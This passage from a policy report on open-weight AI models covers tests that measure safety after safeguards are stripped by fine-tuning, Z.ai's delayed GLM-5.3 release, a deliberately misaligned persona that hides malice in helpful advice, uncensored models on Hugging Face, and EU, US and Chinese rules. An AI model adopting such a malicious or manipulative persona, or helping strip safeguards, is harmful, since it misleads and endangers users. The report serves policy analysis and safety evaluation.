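| Large, weak refusals | 80% | 70% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

The model in the last row has the smallest gap, but it is as dangerous as the other large model after tampering and much more dangerous before it. A small gap is therefore not necessarily a good sign. A developer deciding whether to release a model should look mainly at its ability after tampering. The gap is more useful for measuring how much of a model's apparent safety depends on refusals that someone can remove.

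The measure is also crude. The knowledge questions are multiple choice with four options, so a model that guessed every answer and never refused would score 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues say that a better test would use realistic requests with answers written by experts, but they know of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous. In a summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), they acknowledge that the toolkit has small sets of questions and only two ways of removing safeguards.

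Few developers publish anything comparable. Dombrowski and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta had said it assessed chemical, biological and nuclear risks for its Llama models but had given no methods or results. Alibaba had reported a brief safety test of Qwen 2.5, apparently without tampering with the model, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

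That finding predates GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, call worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. But when they describe how Z.ai released GLM-5.3, they mention only "safety evaluations" and don't say whether these included tampering tests.

### Do the tests cover harmful personas?

OpenAI's test covered biology and hacking, and FAR.AI's toolkit also covers chemistry. Neither measures whether someone could turn a model into a manipulative companion or a convincing extremist. A model could pass both and still be easy to turn into a chatbot that persuades lonely people to spend money or cut off their friends.

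Tse and colleagues come closest to covering this. Their framework adopts red lines that include large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. But the worst-case tests they cite as examples are about biology and hacking.

There is a reasonable case for giving personas a lower priority. Small models released years ago can already flatter, insult and seduce, so a new release may add little marginal risk. A biological weapon could also kill far more people than any single chatbot persona is likely to harm.

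This argument is weaker for more persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the model and its training affected how far a conversation shifted people's opinions. A new open model that was much more persuasive than earlier ones would add risk even if it refused every question about weapons.

A test could start from that kind of experiment. The developer would give one copy of the model a manipulative persona, leave another unchanged, and give an older open model the same persona. Researchers could measure how often each one pressured simulated users over long conversations, for example by discouraging them from seeing friends. They could then estimate the marginal risk by comparing the new model with the older one. Simulated users may not react as real people do, but exposing vulnerable people to a manipulative chatbot would be hard to justify.

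### Green, yellow and red zones

Developers have options between publishing everything at once and publishing nothing. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones according to the risk that remains after safety work.

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously altered versions | Publishes the full weights with documentation and watches for problems |
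| Yellow | Tolerable only with further precautions | Releases in stages, or gives access only to vetted researchers, approved users or customers of a hosted service |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The same model could be green in a country where companies fix software quickly and red in one where hospitals run systems that nobody has updated for ten years. But once the weights are public, people in both countries can get them, so the developer would presumably have to plan for the more vulnerable one.

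The framework relies on an overall judgement rather than numerical boundaries. This fits the state of the evidence, but it gives a company a lot of freedom to rate its own product green.

A more basic problem with the yellow zone is that staged release works well only while the developer still controls the model. Once the full weights are out, the only precaution left is the safety training, which people can remove. A staged release that ends with full publication is therefore safe only if something changed along the way to justify treating a yellow model as green. For example, defenders may have fixed the flaws the model could exploit, or testing may have shown that the risk was lower than the developer had feared.

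Casper and colleagues describe technical options between hosting a model and releasing it in full. A developer can keep some of the model's layers on its own server and release the rest, so that users can't run the whole model on their own. This slows the model down, because the two parts must communicate for every word, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Developers can also tie a model to approved hardware, but so far this looks practical only for niche uses.

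A hosted fine-tuning service might be the most useful intermediate stage for personas. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer preparing to release weights would normally leave such a service largely unrestricted, to see realistic misuse before it is too late to respond. If hundreds of customers tried to build companions that discouraged users from leaving, the developer would find out while it could still change its plans. However, customers with the worst intentions might wait for the weights instead of using the service.

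### What did Z.ai's two-week delay achieve?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after completing security assessments and strengthening safeguards. In the meantime, selected partners could use the model in controlled settings. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, so Wagner isn't independent, but the precedent matters if other Chinese developers follow it.

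The delay did less to protect the released model. Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also said only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Of these measures, only the training stays with a downloaded copy, and it gave little protection in the simulated attacks that Anthropic and Irregular ran.

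Z.ai's strongest argument is that the delay gave defenders a head start. It announced a programme, Open Source Shield, to audit selected open-source software and give people access to the model for defensive work. Outsiders would need to know how many flaws the partners found, and how many they fixed before the weights came out, to judge the head start. Neither the Reuters report nor Tse and colleagues' account of the release gives a figure.

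Two weeks is also a short time to find a flaw in software that millions of people use, write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything and persuade everyone to install it. The lag between closed and open models gave defenders more time. Anthropic had been sharing Mythos Preview with selected organizations since April, four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

Z.ai's precaution was also incomplete. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while those of the main model were still on hold. Anthropic later used Flash to turn a known Chrome flaw into a working attack. Flash may well be less dangerous overall, but attackers could use it without waiting for the main model's weights.

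So the delay set a useful precedent and may have helped some defenders, but there is little sign that it made the published weights safer. It would have been more convincing if it had covered both models and if Z.ai had stated in advance what had to happen before release. For example, Z.ai could have promised to wait until its partners had fixed the most serious flaws they found.

### How the Open Character Training models were released

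Researchers who change personas also have to decide what to publish. Maiya and colleagues trained ten personas that they considered fit for open release and one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. They give two accounts of what they released. In the introduction they write that they "publicly release all model checkpoints and training data", but in the ethics statement they write that "we gate access to weights". Elsewhere they urge researchers to restrict access to risky personas, "in line with our public release".

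The Hugging Face pages mostly reconcile these statements. Maiya and colleagues posted the ten other personas for Gemma together, apparently with no restrictions. They posted the misaligned persona for Llama separately, and visitors must log in, share their contact details and accept conditions before downloading it. The training data for the misaligned persona has the same restrictions. Maiya and colleagues therefore published everything and restricted access only to the misaligned material, though the ethics statement makes the restriction sound broader.

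It is less clear whether the Gemma version of the misaligned persona is restricted. An unofficial copy of its page shows no restriction notice, but the copy may have left it out.

The access restriction did keep some researchers out. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested the other ten personas but left out the misaligned one for lack of access. The notice on the Llama page doesn't state whether anyone reviews requests, so it's hard to tell why the team couldn't get access. *Side Effects of Character Training*, by another group, did test a misaligned Qwen model, so the restriction evidently didn't prevent all outside research.

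The access gate on the malicious persona is a weak barrier to misuse. Maiya and colleagues published their method and code, and retraining a model of this size costs only a few dollars, so someone determined to have such a persona could make one without requesting access. The gate is still worth having because it stops people from downloading the persona by accident and gives the developers some record of who has it. It is little burden to honest researchers if someone answers their requests.

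Which personas to gate is more debatable. One of the ten openly available personas is a sycophantic one that always agrees, heaps on praise and excuses the user's mistakes. It has no malicious purpose, and researchers have good reasons to study it. But for someone in a mental health crisis, a companion that agrees with everything could be more dangerous than a saboteur whose advice is obviously bad.

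## Who answers for a modified model?

Someone who changes an open-weight model's persona usually takes on no new legal duties. The European Union, which has some of the most detailed rules, makes modifiers responsible for the new model only if the change uses more than a set amount of computing, and a typical persona change uses about 1/200,000 of that amount. Companies that offer chatbots to the public face stricter rules, whoever trained the persona.

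Suppose Meta (the original developer) releases a Llama model, a hobbyist (the modifier) retrains it as an affectionate companion, Hugging Face (the host) stores the new version, and a start-up (the deployer) builds a paid app on it. A lonely user of the app then comes to harm. The hobbyist created the persona but probably has the fewest duties of the four.

### What must a developer do in the EU?

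The EU's AI Act sets duties for "providers" of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. This includes companies based outside the EU. The Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train, so even an 8-billion-parameter Llama counts.

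Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such risk, and the Commission can designate others.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
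| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | No | No | Yes |

For the open-source exemption, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, alter and redistribute the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or requires separate permission above a certain number of users. Llama 3.1's licence requires such permission for companies with over 700 million monthly users, so Meta probably can't claim the exemption for that model.

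A developer must therefore let others alter its model to qualify for the lighter rules. A developer that banned all retraining in its licence, perhaps to protect the model's persona, would lose the exemption. Under the guidelines, a licence can still set proportionate limits on dangerous uses. Developers can also verify who is downloading a model, but collecting personal data for any purpose except security counts as payment.

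It is unclear whether GLM-5.3, the model that did so well in Anthropic's hacking tests, crosses the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. By the rule of thumb used earlier, pre-training its predecessor took about 6.8 × 10^24. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. This later work would have had to add about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, nearly half the pre-training figure, to reach the threshold. If it didn't, the Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

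Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers Llama 3.1 but not OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were released three days after the cutoff.

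*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An order to restrict access to a hosted model could work within hours. If the model were open-weight, the Commission could press the developer and European websites to stop offering it, but people who already had the file would keep it.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet their duties. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the Code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who will build on the model, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release.

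### When does a modifier become a provider?

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new model only if the change significantly affects the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

These guidelines date from 18 July 2025. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the one-third criterion. The amendments mainly postponed rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and banned apps that make fake nude images of real people.

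Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, that took

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 operations

A third of this is 2.4 × 10^23, roughly 200,000 times the 1.15 × 10^18 or so used by the persona change costed earlier. The model is the same size in both cases, so the difference is in the amount of text. The persona change used 24 million tokens, and the modifier would have needed 5 trillion to reach that third. At late November prices for an H100, that much training would cost about $490,000 instead of $2.36.

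Removing the safeguards from a much larger model also falls far below the threshold. The second row of the table assumes that Anthropic's chips ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed and counts only the pre-training of GLM-5.3's predecessor.

| Change | Operations used | One third of original training | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New persona for Llama 3.1 8B | 1.15 × 10^18 | 2.4 × 10^23 | About 200,000 times |
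| Removal of GLM-5.3's safeguards | About 3 × 10^21 | At least 2.3 × 10^24 | At least 700 times |

If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Even the lower threshold is about 29,000 times the computing used for the persona change.

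Crossing the threshold that makes a modifier a new provider would also achieve little for most models. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so the provider would document the changes and the added data. A provider who released the modified model as open source would presumably get the usual exemption and need only a copyright policy and a summary of the added data. Neither would show whether a companion chatbot pressures its users. Only the modifier of a model with systemic risk would have to assess the dangers of the new version and notify the Commission.

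The European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". It expects more modifiers to qualify as people use more computing power to modify models.

### Is compute the right test for a change of behaviour?

Compute is a practical measure because a modifier can usually estimate it from a bill, and a relative threshold treats small and large models alike. A stricter rule could also require excessive paperwork, or even a lawyer, for harmless changes such as a teacher making an AI maths tutor more patient.

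But compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn that a compute threshold would miss changes that take little compute but increase risk, such as removing safeguards. They add that a modifier could stop just below the threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which opposes restricting open models, agrees that removing safeguards takes too little compute to reach any such threshold.

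The guidelines could be read differently, because compute is only an indicator and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model meets that test, however little compute it takes. That argument is harder to make because the Commission's own FAQ states that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines aren't binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

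A change of persona fits the wording even less well, because a model can become manipulative without gaining any ability. The Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so it might cover a manipulative version of one of the most advanced models. It wouldn't cover a small Llama model that the law doesn't classify as posing systemic risk, although a small model can still be an effective companion.

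One alternative is to measure behaviour directly. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study prepared for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues consider comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. They also consider using compute and the amount of training data as substitutes for these comparisons.

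A small change to a model's behaviour can be more dangerous than a large one. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, retraining a model to adopt a poetic persona might change every answer and harm nobody, while removing its refusals might change only the 20 answers about weapons or fraud. Counting changed answers would rank the poetic persona as the greater concern, so a useful test would have to examine particular behaviour, such as refusals, deception and responses to users in distress.

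Williams and colleagues consider a test based on whether a modifier has altered a model's safety features. They think it would indicate some risks fairly well, but could be too strict and would not measure how far the change went. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a hybrid legal test that includes compute as only one factor.

A combined test seems better than compute alone, especially now that testing is cheap. The trait comparisons in the persona project described earlier cost about $20, so a company that sells a modified model could afford to run a similar test for refusals and manipulation and publish the results. An anonymous uploader who wants to spread an uncensored model would ignore the requirement, so the main benefit would be catching careless businesses.

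Aviation rules could serve as a template for such a system. Williams and colleagues describe how a company that modifies a certified aircraft must show that the whole aircraft is still safe, while minor changes get lighter treatment. But a regulator could not take every copy of a modified model out of use, because a model file has no equivalent of an aircraft's owner, registration number or limited number of places to land.

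### Who is responsible below the threshold?

If the hobbyist isn't the provider of the retrained Llama, the original provider may still be responsible for its compliance. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick reads the guidelines as implying this even when the original provider did not make the change. Orrick sees an exception if the modified model goes on the market under the modifier's own name or trademark.

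A broad reading of that exception would make thousands of hobbyists into providers, because people who publish a new persona usually give it a new name, and derivatives on Hugging Face appear under the uploader's account. The Commission says, however, that most people who fine-tune models will not have a provider's duties. Another law firm's guide, CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, gives the example of a company that does modest fine-tuning and remains responsible only for the AI system it builds.

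Adapters make the question harder. An adapter is useless without the original weights, so it isn't clear whether someone who publishes one has published a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that gaps in the current definitions make it unclear where such boundaries lie and who has a provider's duties.

Making Meta document a companion it has never seen would be strange. The case for holding the original developer responsible is stronger when the model has systemic risk, because its provider must assess and reduce that risk. The Commission justifies its one-third criterion partly on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such large modifications, which implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones. Cheap safeguard removal is foreseeable, so a developer's risk assessment should cover it, for example with the kind of worst-case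 test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

Williams and colleagues also expect that regulators will need to make original developers reduce the risks from modification. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. With open weights, such rules mainly affect what a developer releases.

The Commission's guidelines don't cover who pays compensation. The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can be liable as if they had made it. Whether a modification is substantial depends on how it changes the product's performance, purpose or risk, and the definition doesn't single out compute. Retraining that is too small to count under the guidelines could therefore still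 be a substantial modification under the directive.

The directive also covers medically recognized psychological harm, which is the kind a companion is most likely to cause. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In the example above, the hobbyist who gave the companion away would probably not be liable, but the start-up that sold it could be. *The Open-Weight Paradox* similarly suggests product liability for those who deploy modified models. The weakness of product liability is that a court can act only after someone has been hurt and has managed to connect the harm to the product.

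### What do the US and Chinese governments say about open weights?

The US government has so far preferred to monitor open models rather than restrict them. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. As Toh and Jain recount, the NTIA recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and act if their abilities grew.

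Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted towards the total, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the outgoing administration had issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, with an exemption for published weights. The new administration announced in May that it would withdraw these controls.

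Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further in support of open weights. It left the decision to release a model to its developer and called for the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It also called for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. This tests a model's apparent values, so a retrained version such as Perplexity's R1 1776 could get very different results from the original.

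CAISI's later assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 fit the NTIA's advice to monitor. The "act" part of that advice is less developed. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill proposing a federal programme to test the most advanced models before release. A government can prevent open weights from spreading only before they are released.

China also relies partly on guidance. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, recommends closer cooperation between open-source communities and the developers of open models. It wants them to strengthen rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses and clarify each party's security obligations. These aims are sensible, but a recommendation gives a developer no power over someone who has already downloaded its model.

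China's binding rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, mainly cover services offered to the public in mainland China. The company offering the service must keep its content lawful, but research that isn't offered to the public is exempt. A Chinese company could therefore study R1 1776 in private but would face legal trouble if it built a public chatbot on it, whatever the model's licence allowed.

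### What do model licences forbid?

Some licences allow almost anything. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Software developers have used both licences for decades, and neither restricts what people use the model for. Perplexity therefore did not need permission to retrain R1 and publish the result.

Meta's Llama licences allow modification, with conditions. Anyone who distributes a model built on Llama 3 or 3.1 must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Meta's acceptable use policy prohibits, among other things, using the models for malware, fraud or disinformation and passing off their answers as human. Someone may therefore train Llama to be a flirtatious companion but may not use it to trick people into thinking they are talking to a person.

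CopyCop, the pro-Russian network of fake news sites, shows why enforcement is difficult. If the network used Llama 3 to write disinformation, it broke Meta's policy, and Meta could end the network's right to use the model. But Meta would first have to discover the use, which took a specialist company many months. It would then have to identify the people responsible and persuade a court with jurisdiction over them to act.

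There is also some legal doubt about whether model weights qualify for copyright, since an algorithm sets them automatically. If they don't, a developer would have to rely on the licence as a contract, and someone who got the weights from a third party might never have agreed to it. A scammer probably wouldn't read the licence. Licences work best on companies with a known address and a reputation to protect, such as a bank that would read the terms before using a modified Llama.

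### What does Hugging Face remove?

A host is better placed than a developer to act against a harmful derivative, because it can delete the main public copy. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that in July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which indicate that someone has removed their safeguards.

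Toh and Jain write that public sites host millions of models, so the 6,500 tagged models would be well under 1 per cent of the total. The uploaders chose the tags themselves, so some tagged models may still refuse many requests, and other models without refusals may carry no tag. The count also doesn't measure how many people use the tagged models.

In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader's other models stayed up, including another GLM-5.3 without safeguards, which users could download only after accepting conditions. Its creator claimed it refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. The site also still hosted a different uploader's GLM-5.3 derivative which, according to its description, was built for offensive cybersecurity and had produced working ransomware in tests.

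Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. Judging by these cases, an advertised purpose can lead to removal but doesn't always. A rule based on labels would be easy to evade, since an uploader could delete two words from a model's name and repost the same file.

Defenders of hosting such models argue that removing refusals doesn't make a model malicious. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing them, told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine". A novelist may want to write a convincing murderer, and a security team may need working attack code to test its own network. Hugging Face itself turned to an open model after the July attack on its systems.

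Weidmann's argument is a good reason not to ban every uncensored model, but it doesn't settle what a large public site should distribute. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the modified models to everyone without restriction. A reasonable middle course would be to require a login for capable models without refusals and to remove those that people advertise for crime.

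The law puts little pressure on hosts to do more. A site that stores other people's models doesn't develop them or offer them under its own name, so it doesn't fit the AI Act's definition of a provider. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content, and a host that knowingly leaves such content up can become liable for it. But a model isn't illegal just because it doesn't refuse requests. Some governments have begun to target narrower categories of model. Williams and colleagues mention a UK bill that created an offence for AI models optimized to produce child sexual abuse material. Whether the offence applies depends on what someone made the model to do.

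Stokel-Walker notes that Hugging Face's policy has become a more pressing question since Nvidia bought the site. Nvidia defends open weights, but it has far more to lose from a scandal than a start-up would.

### Rules for chatbots that people talk to

The law on harmful AI companions is strongest in its rules on deployed chatbots. These rules apply to the company that offers the chatbot, regardless of who trained the persona. That company has an address, customers and usually some income.

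The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices. They include harmful manipulation and harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, both banned since February 2025. An AI companion that tricked a teenager into handing over savings could fall under either ban. Flattery alone probably wouldn't, because the Act requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

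Since 2 August 2026, chatbot makers have also had to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's guidelines also require an AI agent to disclose whom it is acting for. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover the bans or the duty to disclose. National authorities and the Commission share enforcement of the Act, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

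California and New York have laws specifically for AI companions. New York's took effect in November 2025. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft would forbid companies from designing these services to replace human contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent.

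| Rules | Main requirements | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI; no harmful manipulation | National authorities and the Commission |
| California SB 243 | Disclose the AI if users could be misled; have a plan for talk of suicide; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Injured users, who can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York's companion law | Disclose the AI at the start and every three hours; have a plan for talk of suicide | The state's attorney general |
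| China's draft of December 2025 | Remind users after two hours; watch for dependence; have a person take over if a user mentions suicide | The internet regulator and other authorities |

In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to propose a federal law that would override many of them. The order exempts child-safety laws from the proposed override, which may protect at least the parts of the companion laws that concern minors.

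American users can also sue under ordinary liability law. Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, which runs a companion app, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed and treated the app as a product for some claims. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on who is responsible for a chatbot's character.

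A start-up can't escape these duties by pointing out that a hobbyist trained its companion. It also can't rely on tests of the original model, because a new persona might respond to talk of suicide with sympathy but no mention of a crisis line. A deployer therefore needs to test the modified model after every change, and to build safeguards into the app rather than rely only on those in the weights.

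All of these rules depend on a company standing between the model and the user. If the lonely user downloads the companion from Hugging Face and runs it at home, there is no company. The AI Act's duties for deployers don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and California's law applies to those who make a companion platform available to others. Nobody would be required to remind that user to take a break, or to notice if they began to talk about suicide.
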